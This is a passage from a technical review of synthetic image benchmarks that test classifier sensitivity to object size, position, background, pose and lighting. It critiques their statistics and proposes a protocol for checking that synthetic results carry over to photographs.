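| Baseline, 112 pixels | 65.87 | 64.16 | 46.58 | 46.57 |
| Augmented, 56 pixels | 49.14 | 38.47 | 13.19 | 4.49 |
| Augmented, 84 pixels | 65.74 | 58.48 | 33.30 | 20.01 |
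| Augmented, 112 pixels | 72.93 | 68.19 | 45.12 | 36.40 |

Moving small objects from the centre to the corner lowers the baseline network's accuracy by 6.1 points on the object's own background and 1.7 points on a random one. The accuracy in the corner is 0.84 times the accuracy in the centre on the object's own background and 0.81 times on a random one. Position therefore seems to matter much less on a random background if we compare points, but it matters slightly more if we compare ratios. The next table adds the odds ratio and the results for the other network and object size.

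| Effect of moving from centre to corner | Points, own / random | Ratio, own / random | Odds ratio, own / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 56 pixels | −6.1 / −1.7 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
| Baseline, 112 pixels | −1.7 / 0.0 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
| Augmented, 56 pixels | −10.7 / −8.7 | 0.78 / 0.34 | 0.65 / 0.31 |
| Augmented, 112 pixels | −4.7 / −8.7 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.70 |

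In the first row, the conclusion depends on the scale used. Each accuracy was measured on about 50,000 images, so the difference between 6.1 and 1.7 points is far too large to be due to chance, while the difference between 0.84 and 0.81 could be. The most likely explanation is that the baseline network does so badly on random backgrounds that it has little accuracy left to lose. These four numbers are not evidence that an unfamiliar background makes the network less sensitive to position.

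At 112 pixels, position hardly affects the baseline network's accuracy on either background. Size and background do interact, and on all three scales a random background has a larger effect on smaller objects. For centred objects, it lowers accuracy by 29.9 points at 56 pixels and 19.3 points at 112. The accuracy ratios are 0.23 and 0.71, and the odds ratios are 0.15 and 0.45. Part of the reason must be that a small object leaves more of the misleading background in view.

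### A reversal that only the joint test shows

The augmented network's results are the best argument for joint tests. On small objects, it beats the baseline when only the position changes, to the corner (38.47% to 32.53%), and when only the background changes (13.19% to 8.71%). It falls behind when both change (4.49% to 7.03%), a reversal that no choice of scale can remove. At 112 pixels, it trails by ten points when both change.

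Fatima and colleagues write that augmentation raises accuracy in the other three groups. The one exception in their figures is large, centred objects against random backgrounds, where accuracy fell from 46.58% to 45.12%. They suggest that standard augmentation does not address misleading backgrounds and may even increase attention to them. One part of the recipe, CutMix, pastes a patch of one training picture onto another and labels the result in proportion to the area of each. This may encourage a network to name the background when the pasted object is small. That could explain weak results on random backgrounds, but not why accuracy suffers more for objects in the corner than in the centre. Testing this explanation would require adding the parts of the recipe one at a time.

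ImageNet accuracy doesn't reveal these differences either. Another ResNet-50 scores 80.20% on ImageNet, almost the same as the augmented model. But it correctly labelled 55.62% of the large objects placed in the corner of random backgrounds, 19 points more than the augmented model.

The small pictures contain enough information to classify many of the objects. The team trained a ResNet-50 further on equal numbers of pictures from all 12 combinations, and its accuracy on small corner objects against random backgrounds rose from 6.78% to 54.45%. After this training, placing a small object in the corner lowered the network's accuracy by 1.5 points on the object's own background and 0.1 points on a random one. The network had been trained on exactly these kinds of composite, so its accuracy on ordinary photographs may improve much less.

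### What the boxes and backgrounds leave uncontrolled

A box around an object also contains some of its surroundings. When the program pastes a boxed fish onto a street, it pastes a little of the water too, so the "random background" pictures keep some familiar context and may understate how much the network depends on the background. Squeezing every box into a square also distorts long or tall objects, and the squares have visible edges. Where annotators left some objects in a picture unboxed, those objects remain in the background.

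Fatima and colleagues replaced the boxes with masks from Segment Anything, a program that outlines objects. At 112 pixels in the centre, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 72.43% to 55.24% on the object's own background and from 55.85% to 31.34% on a random one. They attribute the fall mainly to poor masks for small, thin objects such as insects. But the loss is greater on random backgrounds, by all three measures, and the strip of original surroundings left inside a box would help most there. Poor masks and lost context probably both contribute. Pasting each masked object back into its own surroundings, at its original size, would help measure the damage from the masks.

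The "random" setting also groups all unfamiliar backgrounds together. The team built a second version with ten classes, most of them dog breeds, on backgrounds from ten other classes, such as bobsled and gondola, that ConvNeXt-Base can easily identify from the background alone. With large objects in the corner, ConvNeXt-Base scored 17.0% on these backgrounds, compared with 60.92% on random backgrounds in the main set. The two versions use different classes, but the model's accuracy on the objects' own backgrounds was similar (79.8% and 76.54%), so the choice of background explains most of the gap.

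Each object class in these sets has only one background class, so a tester cannot tell a generally difficult background from a bad match between an object and its background. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) separates the two by crossing eight kinds of object, such as dog and bus, with eight kinds of background, such as snow and sea. Each of 800 cut-out objects appears at the same size on all eight backgrounds, which makes 6,400 pictures. Three further pictures of each object serve as controls: the original photograph, the object on plain grey, and the object pasted back into its own surroundings. The last control measures the damage from pasting. The hardest pairing is chosen on one set of photographs and measured on another, so a chance result in the first set cannot inflate the measurement.

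### PUG: ImageNet

PUG's larger test set, PUG: ImageNet, varies one factor at a time. It has 724 3D objects from 151 ImageNet classes. Each object appears on 64 backgrounds, in 18 camera orientations, in 18 orientations of its own, at six sizes other than the default, with nine textures and under seven lights. That adds up to 122 pictures per object and 88,328 in total. Every combination of these values would make about 5.7 billion pictures. The team's 64 graphics processors, each rendering one picture per second, would need nearly three years to produce them.

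The table gives top-1 accuracy, averaged over all values of each factor, for five of the 11 models in the team's main comparison. Swin is a type of vision transformer. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

| Model | ImageNet | Camera roll | Size | Texture | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 26.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 13.6 | 29.5 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 37.1 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 8.9 | 34.6 |
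| ViT-Base | 84.3 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 4.1 | 26.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 41.8 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 19.1 | 42.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 35.7 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 33.0 |

Light seems to be by far the hardest factor, but it was tested in a different scene from the others. The team varied size, texture and orientation in a plain scene called SaltFlats, and varied the light in a scene called Opera. A network that does badly in Opera will therefore have a low score for light even if changes in light have no effect on it. (The lights also differ in colour, although the paper describes them as intensities.) The fair comparison is between white and coloured light within Opera, which a tester can make because the published files record the light and the scene for every picture. The design cannot show whether light and scene interact, so that light matters more or less in SaltFlats, because it varies the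 light only in Opera.

Bordes and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet accuracy has no statistically significant relationship with robustness on any factor. Some of their examples are convincing. ViT-Base, for instance, is slightly more accurate than Swin on ImageNet but does worse on every factor. The general claim is weak because it rests on 11 models. For camera yaw (turning left or right), the correlation was 0.12, which with 11 models is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. For camera roll, the correlation was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.08. However, the printed p-values match a sample of nine models. With 11, a correlation of 0.61 would just pass the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

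The 11 models also include both networks trained on ImageNet's labels and networks such as CLIP, which score lower on ImageNet for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Among the three CLIP models, those that are more accurate on ImageNet also do better on every factor except light. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but this pattern illustrates how combining the two groups could hide a relationship that exists within each.

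### MAPS

Galella and colleagues published MAPS in May 2026. It consists of 2,618 3D models of objects in 560 ImageNet classes and a program that renders them on demand. Nine factors can take any value within a range. Four are the camera's direction around the object, elevation, distance and roll. Three are the light's direction, elevation and power. The other two are the hue and saturation of a plain coloured background.

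For their own experiment, the team used 100 of the 560 classes and made 5,000 pictures of each object by Latin hypercube sampling. They ran 20 classifiers on these pictures, 15 convolutional networks and five transformers, all trained on ImageNet alone. Almost no two pictures differ in only one factor, so the team could not just compare pairs and instead fitted a formula that predicts each network's result from the nine settings.

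The result they predicted was the decision margin:

y_c(θ) = z_c(θ) − max z_i(θ), taken over all classes i other than c

Here θ stands for the nine settings, c is the correct class, and z_i is the logit of class i, the network's raw score before conversion into probabilities. If a strawberry's logit is 12 and the highest logit among the other classes is 9.5, the margin is 2.5. The margin is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size shows how close the network was to changing its answer. A change in the scene that raises all logits equally does not affect the margin.

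The team fitted two formulas for each pair of network and object. The linear formula gives each factor a fixed effect. The polynomial formula adds squares, which allow curved effects, and products of two factors, which allow interactions. Both use the sine and cosine of each angle, so that 359 degrees counts as close to 1 degree. Before fitting, the team standardised the factors and the margin by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. They tested the formulas on pictures left out of the fitting.

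Camera distance had the largest average effect in the linear formula, and greater distance lowered the margin. Camera roll, background saturation and camera elevation also had considerable effects, and lighting mattered less. In the polynomial formula, elevation had a strong squared effect, since views from far above or far below the object lowered the margin much more than moderate ones. A straight line cannot capture a drop at both ends of a range, so the linear formula probably understates the effect of elevation. Distance and elevation were among the top three factors for all 20 networks, regardless of their ImageNet accuracy.

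The order of the leading factors was similar across networks, but the finer details differed. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, have nearly identical accuracy on ImageNet (69.76% and 69.78%) and similar accuracy on the MAPS pictures. Choosing between them by accuracy alone would miss marked differences in their sensitivity to background saturation and to the power of the light. The two networks were also confident in different parts of a full cross product of 100 background hues and 100 camera directions, which the team rendered for one strawberry.

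When Galella and colleagues grouped the networks by the similarity of their sensitivities, the newest convolutional networks, the ConvNeXts, were grouped with the transformers rather than with the older convolutional networks. The team concludes that detailed design choices matter more than the broad distinction between convolutional networks and transformers. But the grouping could also reflect differences in accuracy or training. The ConvNeXts and transformers all score between 79.7% and 84.1% on ImageNet, while the other 12 networks all score below 78%. Newer networks also tend to have newer training recipes, and the two ResNet-50s in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet showed how much the recipe can change results when the design stays the same. Training an old and a new design with the same recipe would help separate these explanations.

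### "Dominant" within the sampled range

The finding that camera distance and elevation dominate needs a qualification that follows from the mathematics of the method and is not a conclusion of Galella and colleagues. If a factor changes the margin by b per unit, its coefficient after standardising is

β = b × s_x / s_y

where s_x is the standard deviation of the factor and s_y that of the margin. The value of s_x depends on the range that the tester chose. MAPS varies the camera's distance from 1 to 8, where 1 is the width of the sphere that each object fits into. Over that range, the object's apparent width shrinks to roughly an eighth. A narrower range would have given distance a smaller coefficient with exactly the same networks and objects.

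In a hypothetical example, the margin falls by one for each unit of distance. Elevation adds variation with a standard deviation of one, and all factors other than distance, including elevation, together produce a standard deviation of two.

| Size of the standardised coefficient | Distance from 1 to 8 | Distance from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera distance | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Camera elevation | 0.35 | 0.48 |

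Distance dominates in the first column and elevation in the second, although the network responds to each unit of distance in the same way in both. Which factor dominates therefore depends on both the network and the ranges sampled. MAPS also lets elevation run from directly above the object to directly below it, though cameras rarely view a chair from underneath. Fatima and colleagues' observation that size affects accuracy far more than position calls for the same caution, because they compared a fourfold change in area with a single move to one corner.

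Comparisons between the 20 networks are safer because all were tested over the same ranges, but they can still mislead because the divisor s_y differs between networks. Suppose two networks lose the same margin per unit of distance, but one is less sensitive to everything else. Its margin varies less overall, so its β for distance will be larger and it will look more sensitive to distance. Publishing b alongside β would let readers see the difference, although b is also imperfect for comparisons because networks produce logits on different scales.

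A factor can also have a large effect on the margin without causing many mistakes. A fall from 12 to 8 counts as much in the regression as a fall from 2 to −2, but only the second changes the classifier's answer. To support a claim about failures, a tester should also plot accuracy against distance and elevation. The ranges of both should match the intended use. For a camera on a shop ceiling, they might be 30 to 60 degrees above the horizontal and the distances between the camera and the shelves. A different factor may matter most within those ranges.

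### Testing again after a repair

Testers who find a dominant factor often try to make the network less sensitive to it. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) shows why the next test should again cover all the factors. It uses analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a model's results among the factors the experimenter changed. In one experiment, background complexity was the main weakness, with a sensitivity score of 89.8. Further training with a penalty for relying on the background and light direction cut that score to 9.8, and the score for light direction from 5.8 to 1.8.

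Meanwhile, the model's sensitivity to camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5, and its sensitivity to light intensity rose from 10.3 to 97.6. The paper calls this sensitivity transfer and suggests, but does not establish, that the model began relying on other irrelevant cues when training suppressed the first ones. The repair would have looked successful if the second test had varied only the background.

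## Checking that synthetic results carry over to photographs

Even a test that varies every factor shows only how a classifier handles pasted or rendered pictures. Applying the result to photographs raises four objections: the test pictures look artificial, the objects may be unrecognisable, rare cases count as much as common ones, and a better score may not lead to better results on photographs.

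### Pictures that look artificial

A classifier may fail on a small pasted object because the object has a hard outline, and the tester would wrongly blame the object's size. Yung and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe three safeguards in SI-Score. They cut the objects out of real photographs instead of rendering them, average over more than 1,000 object-background pairs, and compare networks with each other instead of interpreting absolute accuracy.

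The cut-outs keep their real surfaces, but they still have pasted edges. The team argues that these edges matter little because other researchers successfully trained leading segmentation networks on pasted pictures. But a network trained on such pictures can learn to ignore the edges, while ordinary ImageNet classifiers have had little opportunity to do so before being tested on SI-Score.

Artefacts can matter even in training. *Pose Estimation of Specific Rigid Objects* (2021) compares networks trained to find objects and estimate their pose from two kinds of picture: rendered objects pasted onto backgrounds, and complete scenes rendered by simulating light. The complete scenes gave an average improvement of 35.9% over pasted pictures with the objects in identical poses, and 25.5% over a second pasted version. Realism mattered more for finding the objects than for estimating their pose.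 When only the pose networks were trained on pasted pictures, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 60.0% on one set of objects and from 68.5% to 58.9% on another, but rose from 57.4% to 58.5% on a third. The pasted objects were renderings, so the problem may be smaller for objects cut out of photographs.

Averaging over 1,000 pairs evens out the peculiarities of individual objects and backgrounds, but it can't remove a defect that all the pictures share, such as the edge left by pasting an object onto a background.

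The third safeguard, comparing networks, depends on how much the artefacts harm each one. Let A_i(v) be the accuracy of network i on photographs at factor value v, and d_i(v) the accuracy it loses to artefacts. Its measured accuracy is M_i(v) = A_i(v) − d_i(v), and the measured difference between two networks is

M₁(v) − M₂(v) = [A₁(v) − A₂(v)] − [d₁(v) − d₂(v)]

The last bracket is zero only if the artefacts lower both networks' accuracy by the same amount. Suppose two networks would each score 80% on photographs, but pasting lowers one's score by 5 points and the other's by 15. The first will then look ten points better. Networks do differ in this way. In ImageNet-E, the editing process alone lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy more than a ConvNeXt-B's.

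Comparing the shapes of the accuracy curves is safer, because a loss of the same number of percentage points at every object size cancels out. SI-Score instead divides by the network's best accuracy, which cancels a loss of the same fraction at every size. Neither method helps if pasted outlines lower accuracy more for small objects than for large ones.

*PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how differently networks respond to renderings and photographs. It tests 31 networks from ten families on renderings and photographs of the same 125 objects. The task is to search 162 renderings of an object for those closest in pose to a query picture, rather than to classify the picture. The search uses the network's internal features to judge similarity. The query is either another rendering or one of 20,042 photographs. The main score, nDCG@5, reaches its maximum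 of 1 when the top five matches are the five closest poses in the right order.

| Family | Trained on | Score with renderings | Score with photographs | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled pictures | 0.932 | 0.736 | 21.0% |
| MAE | Pictures with hidden parts to fill in | 0.925 | 0.713 | 23.0% |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled pictures | 0.912 | 0.692 | 24.1% |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 0.904 | 0.634 | 29.8% |
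| DINO (original) | Unlabelled pictures | 0.918 | 0.626 | 31.8% |
| DeiT III | Labelled pictures | 0.879 | 0.524 | 40.4% |

DeiT III lost nearly twice as large a share of its score as DINOv2 when tested on photographs instead of renderings, so a comparison on renderings alone would overstate how well DeiT III handles photographs. DeiT III lost the most on every measure the team tried. It is less certain that DINOv2 loses the least, because MAE lost less when the team scored the average rank of the correct poses. The losses can't be attributed to rendering alone, because the photographs had clutter, hidden parts and varied lighting that the renderings lacked.

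### Objects that may not be recognisable

A classifier's failure to name a rendered teapot is a weakness only if people can recognize the teapot. Galella and colleagues inspected every 3D model in MAPS by eye, then ran an automatic search for at least one view of each object that a trained network labels correctly.

They used an optimiser called CMA-ES, which needs only a score for each attempt. It draws a batch of random settings for the nine factors, renders a picture for each, and scores each picture by the log-probability the network assigns to the correct class. It then adjusts the centre and spread of its random draws to favour the settings that scored best, and draws the next batch. The search ends when the network ranks the correct class first for at least one picture, or after a maximum number of rounds.

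The search succeeded for 2,581 of the 2,618 objects with AlexNet (98.6%), 2,604 with ResNet-50 (99.5%) and 2,605 with ViT-B/16 (99.5%). With ViT-B/16, it took a median of seven rounds. All three networks failed on the same five objects, mostly long ones such as a bullet train, a chain and a steam locomotive, which covered very few pixels even at the shortest camera distance. Once the team allowed the camera to come closer, ViT-B/16 recognised all five.

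The check makes a badly broken 3D model or a wrong label unlikely. But one success after many attempts is weak evidence, as it was for the best of 324 crops, and an optimiser searching for a high "teapot" score may find a picture that scores highly by accident. One good view also doesn't show that the object is recognisable in the 5,000 views of the main experiment, some of which are from far away or directly below. Nearly all the networks did badly on eels, for example, and without a human comparison it is unclear whether people would also struggle with those pictures.

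In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects from ImageNet classes without a background, both upright and in unusual poses, which gave 147 pictures. For each picture, people and networks chose between the correct name and one wrong name, so guessing would score 50%. The 24 participants first saw the pictures for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern, and later saw them again without a time limit.

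| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Average of five vision networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With no time limit, people took about two seconds per picture and recognised unusual poses as well as upright ones. The pictures therefore contained enough information to choose the right name, and the networks failed to use it. The time limits made a large difference, so a tester who only wants to know whether a picture is recognisable should not set one.

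The team also checked whether rendering had caused the networks' errors. The five networks scored between 91.1% and 100% when the objects were within ten degrees of upright, so rendering evidently did little harm there. It could still do more harm in unusual poses, and a choice between two names is too easy to reveal a small effect. The two names may also have helped people, since someone who sees "stretcher" and "matchstick" can look at the picture again with both in mind. Their 98.9% is therefore probably higher than the share of objects they would name without help.

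An object can also look real to people and still differ from the photographs a network has learned from. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) give an example in *3DB*, which describes a program for testing networks on rendered scenes. They rendered one 3D model for each of 16 classes in an easy pose on plain white. A ResNet-18 correctly labelled 100% of the lemon pictures and 96.8% of the banana pictures, compared with 76.0% and 82.0% of the ImageNet photographs of those objects. But it correctly labelled only 17.5% of the bowl pictures and 13.4% of the mug pictures, compared with 84.0% and 42.0% of the photographs.

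The network had more trouble classifying the mug when its inside was visible. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so the network may have relied on coffee that the rendered mug lacked. If so, a better renderer would not help. Low initial accuracy also makes further drops harder to detect, so shrinking or turning this bowl would reveal little about the network.

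### Equal weight for rare and common cases

Controlled tests usually include every factor value equally often. They therefore measure accuracy as precisely for rare values as for common ones, but the plain average over all values is not the accuracy to expect in use. In the household scenes collected for *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025), objects cover between 2% and 22% of the picture. Only 21 of the 100 object sizes in SI-Score fall within that range.

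A tester can correct for this by weighting each value by how often it occurs in the intended use:

expected accuracy = Σ w(v) × A(v)

Here A(v) is the accuracy at factor value v, and w(v) is the share of pictures in a given use that have that value. The next table applies the formula to two invented models and two invented uses.

| Object's share of the picture | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B | Weight in product photographs | Weight for a ceiling camera |
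|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 70% | 68% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 85% | 75% | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With equal weights, the models score almost the same, 65.0% for A and 64.3% for B. A should do better on product photographs, with 79.0% to B's 72.0%, and B should do better on pictures from the ceiling camera, with 57.9% to A's 53.5%. The tester can estimate the weights by measuring the objects in a few hundred pictures from the camera.

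The calculation assumes that accuracy at each size is the same in use as in the test. The artefacts must therefore not lower accuracy, and the other factors must have the same mix at each size as in the test, or at least the same average effect. If the ceiling camera's small objects are also badly lit, 53.5% is probably too high for model A. A test that varied size and lighting together would solve this, because the tester could then weight each combination. Comparing A with B requires weaker assumptions, since any loss that affects both models equally cancels out. Galella and colleagues accordingly do not intend MAPS as a measure of absolute robustness in deployment.

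Weighting also changes the precision of the result. If model A's 40% comes from only 100 pictures, its standard error is 4.9 points, and with a weight of 0.60 it adds 2.9 points of error to the expected accuracy, so it makes sense to make more pictures at the most common values.

The same correction applies to a test set that over-represents difficult cases. Ollikka and colleagues chose 45 of their 96 pictures of unusual poses because EfficientNet-L2, a network they left out of the comparison, got them wrong. The five tested networks averaged 54.2% on those pictures and 80.0% on the other 51, while people did about equally well on both. An earlier study had found that EfficientNet-L2 fails on 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two groups by that rate raises the networks' expected accuracy from 67.1% to about 76% (0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2), which is still more than 20 points below people's.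 This assumes that the chosen pictures are typical of the poses that EfficientNet-L2 gets right and wrong.

### Gains that may not appear on photographs

Taori and colleagues found only a weak link between classifiers' results on computed corruptions and their results on new photographs. The link may be stronger for tests of object size, position or rotation, because small, off-centre and tilted objects are common in ordinary photographs.

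To find out, a tester would make the same change to the same objects in both kinds of picture and compare the effects:

E_photo = A_photo(large) − A_photo(small)

E_synth = A_synth(large) − A_synth(small)

If size affects accuracy similarly in synthetic pictures and in photographs, the synthetic test has measured the effect of size correctly, even if accuracy is lower on synthetic pictures at every size.

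Leclerc and colleagues report that the weaknesses they found with *3DB* match failures in the physical world. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) pairs photographs with matching renders. To make each render, the team removed the object from the photograph, filled the gap with background using Photoshop, and rendered a 3D model of the object in the same place and pose. Of the 116 pairs, 56 used 3D models of 17 objects whose exact real counterparts the team had found in photographs online, such as a particular Mercedes coupé.

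The pairs were meant for a qualitative comparison, and 116 is a small sample for anything more. If a classifier got exactly one of the two pictures right in 23 pairs, the 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy would be about eight percentage points. Each pair also shows the object in a single pose, so it can reveal whether rendering changes the classifier's answer for that pose, but not whether turning the object has the same effect in renders and photographs.

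*PoseBench* has far more photographs, and the ten families rank similarly on its renderings and photographs. The rank correlation, calculated from the published averages, is 0.88, although with only ten families the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. However, DeiT III dropped from seventh on renderings to last on photographs, and the original DINO dropped from fourth to sixth.

The best choice of layer carried over less well. Yeasmin and colleagues took features from four depths in each of 31 networks. Features from about 45% of the way through worked best for 22 networks on renderings, but on photographs, features from about 70% of the way through or from the final layer worked best for 18. A developer who chose a layer using renderings alone would often have picked one too early in the network.

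There is also some evidence that repairs based on a synthetic test can help with real photographs. In the ImageNet-E study, training on new backgrounds improved a ResNet-50's ordinary ImageNet accuracy. But this result comes from a single network, and ordinary accuracy does not show whether the network became less sensitive to backgrounds.

### Tests of current models

Galella and colleagues used MAPS to test older models from the TorchVision library. *PoseBench* includes newer networks, such as the DINOv3 family from 2025. The smallest DINOv3 network, with 21 million parameters, scored 0.777 on photographs using its best layer, and the largest DINOv2 network, with 1.1 billion, scored 0.771. The difference is within the margin of error, so the larger network had no clear advantage. *PoseBench* cropped every picture to the object and rescaled it, which removes most differences in the object's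 size and position.

In the study of unusual poses, Ollikka and colleagues tested seven multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, on the same choice between two names and got mixed results.

| Model | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
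| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The two Gemini models nearly matched people, so not all neural networks fail on unusual poses. The team could not tell whether these models compared the picture with each suggested name, as people may do, or had seen more unusual poses in training. An answer outside the two options counted as wrong, which may help explain why Claude 3 Opus scored below chance. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models, and the scores may not hold for them.

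Ross and colleagues compared real and synthetic pictures. In their benchmark, Common-O, a model is given two scenes with three to seven objects each and must list every object that appears in both. About 45% of the examples are photographs that the team took, and the rest come from the video game engine Unreal. GPT-4o did best, but only 35% of its lists were exactly right. The models generally did worse on the synthetic pictures, and the gap was smaller for the weaker models.

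The two halves of the benchmark differ in content as well as rendering, so that gap does not measure the effect of rendering alone. The synthetic scenes have unusual backgrounds, such as green marble, and odd proportions, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control. A model that gets few lists right also has little accuracy to lose, so the smaller gap for weak models does not show that they handle synthetic pictures better.

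None of these four studies varies object size or position separately for a multimodal model, and none includes a model released in 2026. SI-Score's results for small and off-centre objects may not hold for the multimodal models now in use, and finding out would require a new test.

### A protocol for a new test

Four checks address most of these objections, and a tester can do the first two before running the full experiment.

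1. **Measure a baseline at the easiest setting.** Run every model on each object when it is large, upright and centred on a plain background, and publish the accuracy for each object. The low scores in *PUG* are hard to interpret without such a baseline. If an object has to be dropped, drop it for all models, and base the decision on people or on a model outside the comparison.

2. **Ask people.** Show them a random sample of pictures from every factor value, including the extremes, with no time limit. Let them name the object freely or choose from the full list of classes. With 100 pictures at each value and human accuracy near 95%, the margin of error is about four points. Where people fail too, leave that value out of any claim about the models' weaknesses.

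3. **Photograph a control set.** Take pictures of some of the same objects at two or three values of the factor, with the room, camera and lighting unchanged. Make synthetic pictures of these objects at the same values, then compare E_photo with E_synth for each model. The objects should include some that the models find hard at the baseline, since easy objects may hide a difference.

4. **Compare the rankings.** Rank the models by the size of the effect in photographs and again in synthetic pictures. Use at least ten models, from several families, and report which ones change places as well as the overall correlation. If two models change places by more than the sampling error, choose between them using the photographs.
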